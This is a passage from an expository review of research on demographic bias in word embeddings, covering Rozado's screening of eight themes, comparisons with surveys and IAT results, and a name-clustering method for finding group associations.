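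The final check is to scramble the training text, retrain the vectors with the same settings and run the identical test, preferably on several scrambled copies. A clear racial gap in scrambled text would show that frequency alone can produce one. Subtracting the scrambled score from the real one could remove too much, because Valentini and colleagues found that frequency shapes the vectors more strongly in scrambled text, where there is little else to learn. The check also requires the training text, which rules it out for the poorly documented 2014 GloVe vectors. The closest substitute for those is to train GloVe on a documented crawl, confirm that the racial gap appears there, and then scramble that text.

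## Positive and negative words across eight demographic themes

The original race and gender tests used different attribute words, so nobody can compare their results directly. In *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* (2020), David Rozado of Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand tested both for whether positive words are closer to one group than to the other, and did the same for age, class, looks, religion, sexual orientation and politics. In most of the vectors, positive words were closer to women than to men, and closer to White first names than to Black ones.

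### Placing words on a group axis

For each comparison, Rozado built a group axis from two lists of words. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* (Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues, 2022) compares such axes to questionnaire scales on which people mark a position between two opposites, such as "good" and "bad".

The main gender axis runs from four male words (man, men, male, males) to four female words (woman, women, female, females). Rozado scaled every vector to length 1, added up the vectors in each list, and scaled the two sums to length 1 as well. If m is the male result and f the female one, the axis is

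g = (f − m) / |f − m|,

and a word with the vector w has the position w · g. A higher position means that the word is closer to the female words, relative to the male ones.

Rozado took the words to place on the axis from the Harvard General Inquirer, a text-analysis dictionary that rates words as positive or negative; 3,623 of these words had vectors. He then calculated the Spearman rank correlation between the words' ratings and their positions, which depends on the order of the positions but not the distances between them.

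In an invented example with two numbers per vector, m is (0.8, 0.6) and f is (0.6, 0.8), so g is about (−0.71, 0.71).

| Word | Rating | Vector | Position | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kind | positive | (0, 1) | 0.71 | 4 |
| lazy | negative | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.48 | 3 |
| honest | positive | (0.96, 0.28) | −0.48 | 2 |
| cruel | negative | (1, 0) | −0.71 | 1 |

The ratings are also ranked, with the two negative words tied at 1.5 and the two positive words tied at 3.5. The correlation between the two sets of ranks is 0.45, which means that in three of the four possible pairings of a positive word with a negative one, the positive word is closer to the female end.

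Because of the ties, the correlation cannot reach 1 even if every positive word lies beyond every negative one. For a long list,

correlation = (2q − 1) × √(3p(1 − p)),

where p is the share of words that are positive and q is the share of pairs in which the positive word has the higher position. With Rozado's word list, the maximum is about 0.86. A correlation of 0.20 means that the positive word has the higher position in about 62% of pairs, compared with 50% if there were no association.

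Rozado first tested the method on axes with an obvious good end and bad end, using word2vec vectors trained on Google News. Positive words were closer to life than to death, to health than to disease, and to democracy than to dictatorship. The vectors also reflected facts about the world. A country's position on an axis of economic development correlated with its economic output, and a car brand's position on a price axis correlated with the average price of its cars.

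### Results for vectors trained on web crawls

The study covered seven sets of ready-made word vectors. Three came from Common Crawl: GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens, an older GloVe set trained on 42 billion, and fastText vectors trained on 600 billion. *Algorithmic Bias and the Biases of the Bias Catchers* (Rozado, 2019), the preprint of the article, lists ordinary correlation coefficients for each set. Rozado found that rank correlations were very similar. In the table, a positive number means that positive words are closer to the second group.

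| First group, second group | GloVe, 42 billion | GloVe, 840 billion | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, women | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Male, female relatives | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Boys, girls | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Masculinity, femininity | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Men's, women's first names | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| White, Black people (group labels) | 0.07 | −0.17 | −0.15 |
| White, Black first names | −0.20 | −0.23 | −0.21 |
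| White, Hispanic people (group labels) | 0.07 | −0.07 | −0.13 |
| White, Asian people (group labels) | −0.08 | −0.09 | −0.01 |
| Old, young | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Poor, rich | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Ugly, beautiful | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Christian, Muslim | −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.20 |
| Religious, non-religious | −0.23 | −0.08 | 0.01 |
| Heterosexual, homosexual | 0.07 | −0.09 | −0.20 |
| Conservative, liberal | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
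| Republican, Democratic Party | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The size of a coefficient matters more here than its statistical significance. With 3,623 words, even a correlation of 0.04 would have a p-value below 0.05, although it would account for less than 0.2% of the variation.

### Why women can be closer to positive words and men to careers

Positive words are closer to the female end on all four gender axes built from ordinary words. Word frequency doesn't explain this, since it would push the result the other way.

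The axis of 200 men's and 200 women's first names, by contrast, is close to neutral in five of the seven models, though not in the fastText web vectors. Several of the women's names, such as Hope, Grace and Faith, are also positive words, which makes the lack of a female lean more surprising. One possible reason, which Rozado did not test, is that "woman" and "feminine" appear in general statements about what women are like, while "Linda" mostly appears in text about a particular Linda.

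The positive lean towards women is compatible with the career and family test, in which men's names were closer than women's to words like "salary". People can think well of a group without thinking that it belongs in powerful jobs. In 1996, the psychologists Peter Glick and Susan Fiske distinguished hostile sexism from benevolent sexism, which praises women as pure and caring but treats them as needing men's protection. In 2002, they and two colleagues described stereotypes of many groups on two scales, warmth and competence. People tended to rate housewives, for example, as warm but not very competent. Embeddings trained on text that reflected such views would place words for women near "gentle" and words for men near "executive".

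Some of the specialised word lists in Rozado's preprint fit this explanation. Averaged over the seven models, women's names were closer than men's to nice rather than mean words (0.12) and to cooperation rather than conflict (0.13). Men's names were closer to words for gaining understanding than to words for losing it (−0.22 for women's names). But the words for women in general were also closer to "intelligent" words than to "dull" ones (0.27), so women don't consistently score as warm but incompetent. The last list has only 38 words, so it is weak evidence either way.

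### First names and group labels for race

Black first names were closer to negative words in most models, as in the original racial names test. Results for group labels, such as "blacks" and "Hispanics", varied in direction. The coefficients for "white" and "black" ranged from −0.19 to 0.21 across the seven models.

Labels such as "white" and "black" represent people poorly because their vectors also reflect the words' use as colours, as in descriptions of wine, clothes and photographs. Rozado's list for Black people also included "african_american", but the GloVe web vectors cover only single words, so the Black end of their axis probably depended on "black" and "blacks" alone. First names refer to people more reliably, but they can also suggest age and class, and many of the Black names are rare, which could push them towards negative words.

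The choice of positive and negative words also matters. The preprint repeated the comparison with the 50 pleasant and unpleasant words from the original IAT.

| Black end of the axis | Rated words | GloVe, 42 billion | GloVe, 840 billion | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group labels | 3,623 | 0.07 | −0.17 | −0.15 |
| First names | 3,623 | −0.20 | −0.23 | −0.21 |
| Group labels | 50 | −0.41 | −0.59 | −0.51 |
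| First names | 50 | −0.39 | −0.48 | −0.42 |

With the short list, the group labels are at least as negative as the names, so the contrast disappears. Rozado concludes that small lists can mislead. But a random sample of 50 words from the long list would rarely turn −0.17 into −0.59, so the particular words must matter too. The IAT's words are extreme, like "heaven" and "filth", and may reflect the symbolism of white and black as colours. The result for names is more robust because its direction is the same with both lists in all seven models.

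These figures also allow a rough comparison between race and gender, since the rated words are the same. In the 840-billion-token GloVe vectors, first names score −0.23 for race and 0.02 for gender. On this measure, the vectors contain a racial association with first names and almost no gender association. The effect sizes in the original tests, 1.41 for race and 1.81 for gender, made the gender association seem stronger.

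### Age, class, looks, religion, sexual orientation and politics

Looks and class have the largest coefficients, but these are the least surprising. The words that define the looks axis, from "ugly" and "unattractive" to "beautiful" and "cute", are themselves negative or positive, so a high correlation is almost automatic and reveals little about how people write about plain-looking individuals. The preprint's list for poverty has a similar problem, because "poor" can describe bad workmanship and "rich" a good sauce. The published article also reports negative associations for middle- and working-class status. Words for youth were moderately closer to positive words than words for old age were.

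The result for Muslims is harder to dismiss because "Muslim" and "Christian" are comparable labels. All seven models placed "Muslim" closer to negative words, with an average coefficient of −0.28. News about wars and terrorism could produce this association without any hostile writing, but a program that used the vectors would pick it up either way. The axis from religious to non-religious words gave weaker and less consistent results. Several models placed non-religious words closer to negative ones.

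The results for sexual orientation differ between models. The preprint contains two versions of this comparison, apparently with slightly different word lists, and the coefficient for the largest GloVe model is −0.09 in one and 0.04 in the other. Because its direction changes so easily, the association is best treated as undetected.

In politics, positive words were closer to words for liberals and Democrats than to words for conservatives and Republicans. Part of the gap may come from words with other meanings, such as "progressive", which can suggest improvement. Some lists are also unbalanced, with "illiberalism" among the abstract conservative ideas and "egalitarianism" among the liberal ones. Party names avoid most of these problems and gave smaller coefficients. An axis built from well-known politicians and commentators still gave coefficients of 0.31, 0.28 and 0.16 in the web-trained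 models, so the choice of words alone probably doesn't explain the pattern.

### Changing the words

Rozado checked whether the results depended on a few words in each list. He removed a random 25%, 50% or 75% of the words that defined an axis, rebuilt the axis and repeated the test, 500 times for each share. Removing a quarter of the words changed the average coefficients very little. Removing half or three quarters often made the coefficients smaller but rarely reversed their direction. Results based on the long lists of first names held even with three quarters of the names removed.

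This check shows that the averages don't depend on any single word, but not that the list represents the group well, because the remaining words are the same kind as the deleted ones. If a researcher deletes half the women's names, the other half are still names. The difference between "Linda" and "woman" appears only when the researcher replaces names with words like "woman".

As a second check, Rozado replaced the 3,623 rated words with 16 other lists, which ranged from 38 words to about 7,000. The results were similar, with an average correlation of 0.84 between lists. Averaged over the seven models in the preprint, Black first names were closer to negative words with all 17 lists, with coefficients from −0.07 to −0.34. Words for women were closer to positive words with all 17, though the coefficient was only 0.02 with the IAT's 50 words. Women's first names and the labels for Black people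 were closer to positive words with some lists and to negative words with others.

Agreement between the models averages 0.77, but some of it may come from shared training data. Three of the seven models were trained on Common Crawl and two others partly on Wikipedia, so a peculiarity of either source could appear in several models.

### Whether researchers overlooked some themes

Rozado argues that research on bias in word vectors had concentrated on too few groups. A search in April 2019 found 28 papers on the subject. Gender appeared in 26 of them and race or ethnicity in 15. Only about a tenth mentioned age or religion, and none mentioned political or sexual orientation. Of the 26 that dealt with gender, 19 described bias against women and none considered bias against men.

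The count is convincing evidence of a narrow focus, although it was based on abstracts and introductions and could miss tests described later in a paper. For example, the preprint's table does not list Caliskan and colleagues' 2017 article as studying age, even though one of the article's ten tests compared young and old people's names.

The reason for the focus is less clear. The preprint's title attributes it to the "biases of the bias catchers", meaning the researchers' own preferences. The published article uses more cautious wording and lists blind spots and a lack of precise terms among the likely causes. Researchers also borrowed many of their word lists from psychology, and sex and race are among the oldest concerns of discrimination law. Counting papers cannot distinguish between these explanations.

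One reply is that these associations should not all count as bias, because an association is not in itself unjust. In Rozado's own trial runs, for example, the vectors placed "dictatorship" near negative words, which people don't consider unfair. A person's politics, unlike race or age, consists partly of opinions that others can reasonably judge. Sweeney and Najafian make a related objection that tests based on distances between vectors cannot explain how an association would lead a program to discriminate.

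The reply applies to every theme, including race and gender, and Rozado partly agrees with it. He uses "bias" for all these associations to stay consistent with earlier studies, but doubts that one word should cover associations with such different causes. His doubt seems right. Researchers who call the negative association of Black names "bias" because of a correlation alone should use the same word for Muslims, old people and conservatives. If they also require evidence of harm, they must supply it for each group.

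### Unequal ends of a race axis

*Whose Centre Holds?* (Ohamadike, Durrheim and Primus, 2026) tested whether the midpoint between the two ends of a group axis is as neutral as it appears. The study built race axes from African and European first names and placed 180 everyday words on them, such as words for tools and places. It used vectors trained on Google News, South African news, and Wiki-News, a mixture of Wikipedia, news and web text, but none trained on Common Crawl.

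The everyday words leaned towards the European names in all three models. If the two ends were equivalent, the words should have scattered evenly around zero. Their average position was −0.31 in Wiki-News, where nearly every word fell on the European side, and −0.04 in each of the other two models. The lean remained in all 1,000 repetitions, each using a random 80% of the names. The researchers interpret it as a sign that whiteness is the unmarked norm in text.

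Wiki-News supports that interpretation most strongly. When the researchers switched to rarer everyday words, the lean nearly vanished in the South African vectors, and in Google News it turned modestly towards the African names for most sets of names. This suggests that word frequency matters a good deal in both. African names are also foreign to most English-language writers, so the axis may partly measure familiarity.

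The second problem is that similarity to the names at one end of the axis can determine the order of the words. Suppose "table" has a similarity of 0.30 to White names and 0.10 to Black names, while "window" has 0.31 and 0.20. Subtracting the White figure from the Black one gives −0.20 and −0.11. Both words fall on the White side, but the difference between them comes almost entirely from their similarity to the Black names. Ohamadike and colleagues found this imbalance in Google News, where similarity to the African names predicted positions on the axis much better than similarity to the European names did. In the South African vectors, similarity to the European names was the better predictor, and in Wiki-News neither was consistently better.

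A shift of every word towards the White end cannot change Rozado's rank correlations, because the order of the words remains the same. Indeed, Rozado's vectors from the Wiki-News text had the weakest association between Black names and negative words (−0.03), although everyday words lean furthest towards European names in vectors from that text. An imbalance between the ends does affect the interpretation, because different patterns can produce the same coefficient, as with a WEAT score. Only separate measurements for each end can distinguish those patterns.

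Rozado's racial axis used American names, which adds a further uncertainty. *Anchoring race* (2026), a companion study of how to build race axes, found that first names work well for the purpose, but that axes built from American names carry over less well to other names and texts than axes built from African and European names. Rozado's coefficients are therefore safest as evidence about the American names used.

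## Comparison with surveys of what people believe

A group axis shows which group a word is associated with in the vectors, but not whether people make the same association. *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs About People?* (Joseph and Morgan, 2020) checked this for 17 themes. The vectors matched people's beliefs about gender well but their beliefs about race and age poorly. Much of this difference may come from the words the researchers asked about.

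### Rating 57 kinds of people

Joseph and Morgan recruited 247 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each person rated four "identities", which are words for kinds of people. The 57 identities included occupations such as judge and nurse, family members, political labels, and insults such as thug and jerk. About 15 people rated each one on 17 scales:

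- **General impressions (3):** how good, how powerful and how active such people are.
- **Age and gender (2):** from baby to over 100, and from always male to always female.
- **Race and ethnicity (5):** what percentage of such people are White, Black, Hispanic or Latino, Asian, and Middle Eastern.
- **Institutions (7):** how strongly the word brings to mind family, politics, justice, medicine, business, education and religion.

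The team also used three existing surveys, which covered the gender of 287 occupations, the personality of 195 nationalities and occupations, and general impressions of 654 identities.

They then measured the same themes in twelve ready-made embeddings, including the GloVe and fastText vectors from Common Crawl. For each theme, they built group axes from several word lists and calculated the identities' positions with seven formulas, most of them from earlier studies. They measured accuracy as the correlation between these positions and the identities' average ratings, and used a regression to estimate how much each choice raised or lowered it.

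### Accuracy by theme

The average correlation was 0.32 across all four surveys and every combination of choices. A careful analyst would probably get a higher correlation, since the average includes weak models such as 50-dimensional vectors trained on tweets.

The vectors were most accurate on medicine, gender, family and justice. Ratings of good and bad ranked in the middle. The vectors were least accurate on age, activity and all five racial and ethnic categories. Among those five categories, they did best on the percentage of Black people and worst on the percentage of Latinos.

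The choice of method mattered less than the theme:

- **Embedding:** The wrong choice could lower the correlation by up to 0.35, though by less among embeddings with 300 numbers per word. The GloVe vectors from Common Crawl were among the best on average. No embedding was best throughout, and nine of the twelve produced the highest correlation for at least one theme.
- **Words that define the axis:** Most lists gave similar results. The exception was gender, where using the words from the survey scale instead of words like "he" and "she" lowered the correlation by about 0.5.
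- **Formula:** Even the most sophisticated formulas brought only small gains.

The exception for gender is large. An analyst who tried only that word list could have concluded that vectors capture gender poorly. The results for race may have a similar problem, because none of the word lists for race used first names. They relied on labels like "black" and "white", which are also colours.

### How the spread of ratings affects accuracy

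Joseph and Morgan found a simpler explanation for most of the differences in accuracy among the 17 themes. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.91 with the variance of the average ratings, which measures how widely the identities differ on a theme. People rated a nurse and a thug very differently on gender, but gave much more similar estimates of the percentage of each who are Latino. When the average ratings are close together, even modest errors in the vectors can change the order of the identities.

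Two invented lists show the effect. All figures are percentages, and every figure from the vectors is wrong by exactly 10 points.

| List | Identity | Women, survey | Women, vectors | Black, survey | Black, vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nurse | 90 | 80 | 20 | 10 |
| 1 | secretary | 90 | 100 | 20 | 30 |
| 1 | mechanic | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | carpenter | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | gospel singer | 60 | 50 | 90 | 80 |
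| 2 | jazz singer | 60 | 70 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | opera singer | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | country singer | 50 | 60 | 10 | 20 |

In the first list, the correlation between survey and vectors is 0.97 for gender and 0.45 for race. In the second it is 0.45 for gender and 0.97 for race, although the vectors are no better or worse than before. If the errors are unrelated to the ratings,

correlation = √(V / (V + E)),

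where V is the variance of the ratings and E is the variance of the errors. Here E is always 100. V is 1,600 for the widely spread ratings and 25 for the others.

Joseph and Morgan accept that a list of racialised identities with little connection to gender might reverse their ranking. Their own list favoured gender in a way they don't discuss. To avoid confusing people, they did not ask about the race of "white", "black", "Hispanic", "Asian" and "Arab", or about the gender of "man", "woman" and four similar words. But they did ask about the gender of mothers, fathers, sisters, brothers, daughters and sons, which are male or female by definition. Including these six words widens the spread for gender, and the list kept no comparable words for race.

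The survey also ranks identities less reliably where their ratings are close together. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 15 answers has a standard error of about 5. Two such surveys could disagree about the order of identities that differ by a few points, so even perfect vectors would have a low correlation with either survey across those identities.

In a second experiment, Joseph and Morgan tested whether the themes on which vectors are accurate are also the ones people rely on when they label others. They asked 402 other people questions such as which of four identities a mother is most likely to also have, or to be seen with. A theme counted as important if people's choices depended heavily on how far apart two identities were on it. The correlation between a theme's importance and the spread of its ratings was 0.86. Joseph and Morgan conclude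 that vectors are most accurate on the themes that matter most for labelling people. This is plausible, but the experiment used the same 57 identities, so a different list could have changed both the spread and the importance.

### Race and gender in ratings of everyday words

An earlier survey partly tests the idea that the order could reverse. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018), in *The Geometry of Culture*, asked 398 Americans to rate 59 words from 0 to 100 on three scales: feminine to masculine, White to African American, and working class to upper class. The words came from seven areas, such as food, sports and first names. The correlations between their word embeddings and the survey ratings were as follows.

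| Vectors | Gender | Class | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, Common Crawl | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| word2vec, Google News | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| fastText, Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| word2vec, Google Books | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.17 |

Gender is again the most accurate theme in every set of vectors. Accuracy for race varies far more between sets, from 0.17 to 0.70. The Google Books figure may be low partly because the team converted that text to lower case, which left fewer word pairs for the racial axis.

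Kozlowski and colleagues also took every pair of words whose ratings differed significantly and checked whether the Google News vectors ranked the two words in the same order as the ratings did. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Area | Gender, correct | Race, correct |
|---|---|---|
| First names | 95.2% | 100% |
| Music | 73.7% | 94.4% |
| Vehicles | 82.4% | 90.9% |
| Sports | 87.9% | 77.4% |
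| Food | 88.2% | 64.7% |
| Clothes | 72.7% | 51.8% |
| Occupations | 91.7% | 36.1% |

In three of the seven areas, the vectors are more accurate on race than on gender, the reverse of the usual order. The spread of the ratings explains the two extremes that Kozlowski and colleagues discuss. First names differed widely on the racial scale, with a standard deviation of 32.5 points, and the vectors ordered every pair correctly. Items of clothing had a standard deviation of only 4.7 points, and the vectors did hardly better than guessing.

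Occupations fit this explanation less well. Random errors in a narrow range should lower accuracy to about 50%, but it is 36%. Chance could account for some of the shortfall, since a single misplaced occupation affects many pairs. Any remaining shortfall must come from something other than random error that pushes occupations the wrong way along the racial axis. News articles may associate jobs with race differently than the respondents do.

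The vectors can also match people's mistaken beliefs. Techno music has roots among Black artists in Detroit, but it fell towards the White end of the scale in both the survey and the vectors.

### Accuracy on single beliefs

A researcher may want to know about one belief, such as how strongly people associate thugs with being Black, rather than about a whole theme. For each identity, Joseph and Morgan listed the other identities that people had rated clearly higher or lower than it on a scale, then calculated the percentage of these that the vectors placed on the correct side. The average was 74.9%, compared with 50% for guessing.

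That figure is probably too optimistic for new data. For each theme, Joseph and Morgan used only the combination of embedding, word list and formula that correlated most strongly with the same survey. Without a survey, a researcher wouldn't know which of the many combinations to choose.

The vectors were almost always accurate for identities with ratings far from the middle of a scale, and much less consistently accurate for the rest. How common a word was and how many meanings it had did not consistently predict accuracy.

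On the scale for the percentage of Black people, respondents thought that 47.3% of criminals and 42.4% of thugs were Black, the two highest averages for any identity. The vectors ranked both words correctly against all the others. Joseph and Morgan could not explain why the vectors did poorly on "liberal", which resembled those two words in the other respects they examined.

This means the vectors captured the most damaging racial stereotypes in the survey better than some milder beliefs. A low average correlation for race therefore doesn't make the vectors safe to use. A program that relies on the position of "criminal" could still reproduce the stereotype, even though the vectors match surveyed beliefs about race poorly on average.

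It is less clear whose beliefs the vectors match. Joseph and Morgan did not record the age, sex or race of the people who rated the identities, because they assumed that members of a culture largely agree. Without that information, nobody can check whether the vectors match the views of Black and White respondents equally well.

### Surveys of occupations and ethnic stereotypes

Joseph and Morgan cite *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2018) as further evidence that vectors capture gender better than ethnicity. They give its correlations as 0.65 for gender and 0.15 for ethnicity, but in the study these are r² values, the share of variation explained. The correlations are their square roots, about 0.81 and 0.39. The difference is still large, but the two figures come from very different comparisons.

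Garg and colleagues averaged the vectors of words for each group, then measured which average an occupation or adjective was closer to. They used words such as "she" and "daughter" for gender and common surnames for ethnicity. The table lists the published r² and its square root.

| What the vectors were compared with | Training text | r² | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's gender stereotypes of occupations | Google News | 0.655 | 0.81 |
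| Gender stereotypes of 230 adjectives, 1977 and 1990 | Historical American text | at least 0.095 | at least 0.31 |
| Students' stereotypes of Chinese people, 1933 to 1969 | Historical American text | 0.146 | 0.38 |
| Women's share of occupations, 2015 | Google News | 0.499 | 0.71 |
| Hispanic share of occupations, 2010 | Google News | 0.279 | 0.53 |
| Asian share of occupations, 2010 | Google News | 0.065 | 0.25 |

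Joseph and Morgan cite the figures in the first and third rows, but the first comes from occupations in modern news and the third from character traits in older text. Comparing the second and third rows is fairer, since both concern traits in historical text, and in that comparison the advantage for gender disappears.

Embedding bias correlates more strongly with workers' shares of occupations for gender than for race. This may again be partly because the percentages vary more for gender, since women make up almost none of the workers in some occupations and nearly all in others, while few occupations are mostly Asian.

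None of these results concern Black Americans, whom Garg and colleagues left out because Black and White Americans share many surnames. The study therefore supports the claim that accuracy differs between gender and some ethnic groups, but it provides no evidence about how well vectors capture beliefs about Black people.

Garg and colleagues' most useful result for gender separates stereotypes from employment figures. Word vectors could match people's stereotypes of occupations simply because both reflect who does each job. For 44 occupations, the researchers used the real percentage of women to predict both the stereotype ratings and the positions in the vectors, then compared the residuals. If people considered an occupation more female than its workforce would suggest, the vectors usually placed it further towards women than predicted too. The residuals had a correlation of 0.81, which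 is good evidence that the vectors contain the stereotype as well as the employment figures.

The study also tracked both kinds of association in American text from the 1910s to the 1990s. On average, words for occupations were closer to words for men than to words for women in every decade, but the gap narrowed from the 1950s on as women's share of those jobs grew. The adjectives most closely associated with Asian surnames included "barbaric" and "monstrous" in 1910, and "passive" and "sensitive" in 1990.

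Surveys found some of the same change. For traits in both the 1933 and 1969 surveys, changes in students' stereotypes of Chinese people correlated with changes in the vectors at about 0.69. But the respondents were all Princeton undergraduates, whose views may have changed differently from those of the country as a whole.

### Predicting the results of 95 IATs

IAT results offer another comparison, but the ten tests of 2017 included too few IATs to show whether associations that are stronger in vectors are also stronger in people. Bhatia and Walasek (2023), in *Predicting implicit attitudes with natural language data*, therefore used 95 IATs with about 200,000 complete responses. Each IAT compared how good or bad two things seem, with pairs ranging from gay and straight people to dogs and cats.

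They first applied the WEAT to word2vec vectors from Google News, without dividing by the standard deviation, because the division made different IATs hard to compare. They then tried a method that learns from human ratings:

1. Take 13,915 common words that people have rated from 1 (unpleasant) to 9 (pleasant).
2. Fit a regression that predicts a word's rating from the 300 numbers in its vector.
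3. Use the regression to estimate how pleasant each thing in an IAT is.
4. Subtract one estimate from the other to predict the average IAT score.

In the table, R² is the share of the variation between the 95 average IAT scores that each method explains.

| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| WEAT with the IAT's own pleasant and unpleasant words | 0.13 |
| WEAT with all the rated words, split into two halves | 0.20 |
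| Regression on the rated words | 0.26 |
| People's stated preference between the two things | 0.24 |
| Regression and stated preference together | 0.41 |

The regression explained only about a quarter of the variation, twice as much as the original WEAT. This improvement suggests that some of the poor match in earlier studies came from the WEAT's formula and short word lists.

Bhatia and Walasek also applied the regression to the four 2017 pleasantness tests that have human results, including the IAT with White and Black names. The correlation between predicted and actual sizes rose from 0.26 to 0.58, but with only four tests, that improvement could easily be due to chance.

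Accuracy varied by topic, but the published results do not separate race from gender. R² was 0.55 for IATs that used words and only 0.12 for those that used pictures. For the picture tests, the researchers had to represent each set of photographs with a single phrase of their own choosing, such as "old_people", which is a poor substitute. The regression predicted that people would prefer old people to young ones, the opposite of what the IAT found. It also reversed the preference between Pepsi and Coke, probably because "coke" is also a drug and a fuel. When Bhatia and Walasek added words that participants had suggested for the pictures, the overall R² rose from 0.26 to 0.32.

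These errors resemble the problem with race in the surveys. A theme can appear to be missing from the vectors only because the researcher chose a poor word for it.

Predictions were also better for topics on which participants felt strong cultural pressure to think a certain way. Race may well be such a topic, but Bhatia and Walasek did not report a separate figure for it. All 95 tests were about good and bad, so they provide no comparison for the gender stereotypes in the career and family test.

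### Own opinions and perceived opinions

People in the same project had also answered eleven questions about their attitudes. Most were about their own feelings, and the vectors predicted these answers poorly. The vectors best predicted answers to a question about how the culture regards the two things, with an R² of 0.13, half that for the IAT scores.

This helps reconcile the IAT results with the high correlations for gender in surveys. Kozlowski and colleagues asked respondents how masculine a steak is, not whether they like steak or think men should eat it. Respondents could answer from what they knew of common associations, even if they rejected them. Vectors learned from many people's writing should match that shared knowledge better than they match anyone's own preferences.

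The result also fits the "bias of crowds" view that average IAT scores reflect people's surroundings. Bhatia and Walasek go further and argue that language "uniquely" tracks implicit attitudes. They base this on a factor analysis, which groups measures that rise and fall together. The analysis put the IAT scores and the vectors' predictions in one group and the questions about personal feelings in another.

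That claim is too strong. People's stated preferences explained 24% of the variation in IAT scores, almost as much as the 26% that the vectors explained. Nine of the eleven questions asked about personal feelings in similar words, so they would tend to form a group of their own whatever the IAT measures. The evidence better supports the conclusion that vectors add information the questions miss, since combining the two raised R² to 0.41.

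Word vectors trained on web text also resemble IAT results in how they rate social groups on warmth and competence. In a 2019 study that Durrheim and colleagues describe, Benedek Kurdi and colleagues placed 20 groups, such as professionals and unemployed people, on these two scales, using vectors trained on 600 billion tokens of online text. The theory behind the scales predicts that groups high on one will often be low on the other. But groups closer to "friendly" also tended to be closer to "smart", both in the vectors and in IATs. Vectors and reaction times may therefore both reflect a general sense of which groups are good, rather than the mixed stereotypes that people report in surveys.

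### Comparisons with newer language models

More recent studies compare people with language models that generate text. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) builds networks from the word associations of people and models, then measures how strongly one word evokes another. The results for people and models matched most clearly on gender stereotypes, such as the links from "feminine" to "compassionate" and from "masculine" to "forceful". "Christian" also evoked more positive associations than "Muslim", in line with IAT research on Western participants.

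This advantage for gender also appears in the surveys of word vectors, but it does not show that newer models represent gender better than religion or ethnicity, because the researchers tested gender with stereotypes and the other two with positive and negative words. The 2017 tests of gender and race differed in the same way.

*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) examines whether indirect and direct measures agree within models. Straattaal is a Dutch way of speaking that draws on several ethnic communities. The researchers gave models a word association task with names and had them rate ethnic groups directly. Models with more stereotyped associations tended to give more stereotyped ratings. The correlation was 0.67 when the association task stated the ethnic background and language of the people named, and weaker but still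 significant when it did not.

The researchers point out that the higher figure may be partly due to the two tasks becoming more similar once both mention ethnicity. The figure also measures differences between models, so we can't conclude from it that any of them matches Dutch speakers' attitudes. A model could be consistent across both tasks and still be either more or less prejudiced than the people who wrote its training text.

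## Groups found from names, and race and gender combined

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the groups in advance, and most experiments tested one demographic theme at a time. That approach can't reveal an association with a group nobody thought to test, or one that applies to Black women but not to women or Black people in general. One team instead had a program form the groups from a list of names, and others measured race and gender together.

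### How a program finds groups and associations

Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, gave a program a set of word vectors and a list of first names, without any information about race, gender or age. The program works in six steps:

1. It cleans the list, which contains US first names with at least 1,000 births between 1938 and 2017. A classifier learns to tell names from other words, and the program drops the 20% of names that it finds least name-like. The aim is to remove ambiguous names such as "May" and "Virginia".
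2. It sorts the remaining names into 12 groups by k-means clustering. This method assigns each vector to the nearest of 12 centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats.
3. It sorts the 30,000 most common lower-case words into 64 topics, such as food and occupations, by the same method.
4. Within each topic, it assigns every word to the nearest group of names, then keeps the three highest-scoring words for each group.
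5. It compares each group's score with the scores it gets after rotating the word vectors at random.
6. It applies a stricter threshold for significance to limit the number of false discoveries.

The score in step 4 is

(average of the group's names − average of the 12 groups) · (word − average of the topic).

The subtractions remove what all names share and what all words in the topic share. A food word, for example, scores highly only if it differs from other food words in the same direction as the group's names differ from other names.

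Step 5 is necessary because a program that can choose from hundreds of words will find three high-scoring ones for any group. A rotation turns all the word vectors together, so "bread" stays as close to "butter" as before, but the words lose any alignment with the names. The program then chooses the best words again and records their score. It does this 10,000 times, and the p-value is the share of rotations that score at least as high as the unrotated vectors.

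Twelve groups and 64 topics give 768 possible associations, so about 38 would pass a threshold of 0.05 by chance even if none were real. The program therefore uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which lowers the threshold so that no more than about 5% of the reported associations should be false. The researchers ran it on word2vec vectors from Google News and on fastText and GloVe vectors from the web.

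A significant result means that names and words align better than chance, but it doesn't identify the cause. Word frequency could be one cause, since it shapes the vectors of both names and words, and a rotation would also break any alignment it produced.

### The groups in three sets of vectors

The researchers looked up the demographic make-up of each group only after the program had formed it. The table shows eight of the 12 groups in word2vec.

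| Typical names | Female | Average birth year | Largest racial or ethnic shares | Some associated words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janice, Jeanette | 98% | 1968 | 84% White | registered nurse, homemaker, knitting |
| Amanda, Renee | 98% | 1983 | 89% White | hostess, cheerleader, volleyball |
| Kayla, Carsyn | 78% | 1993 | 95% White | classmate, sophomore, snowboarder |
| Latisha, Takiyah | 89% | 1978 | 48% Black, 47% White | niece, pastor, civil rights |
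| Dashaun, Jamell | 5% | 1984 | 59% White, 32% Black | cornerback, cab driver, aggravated robbery |
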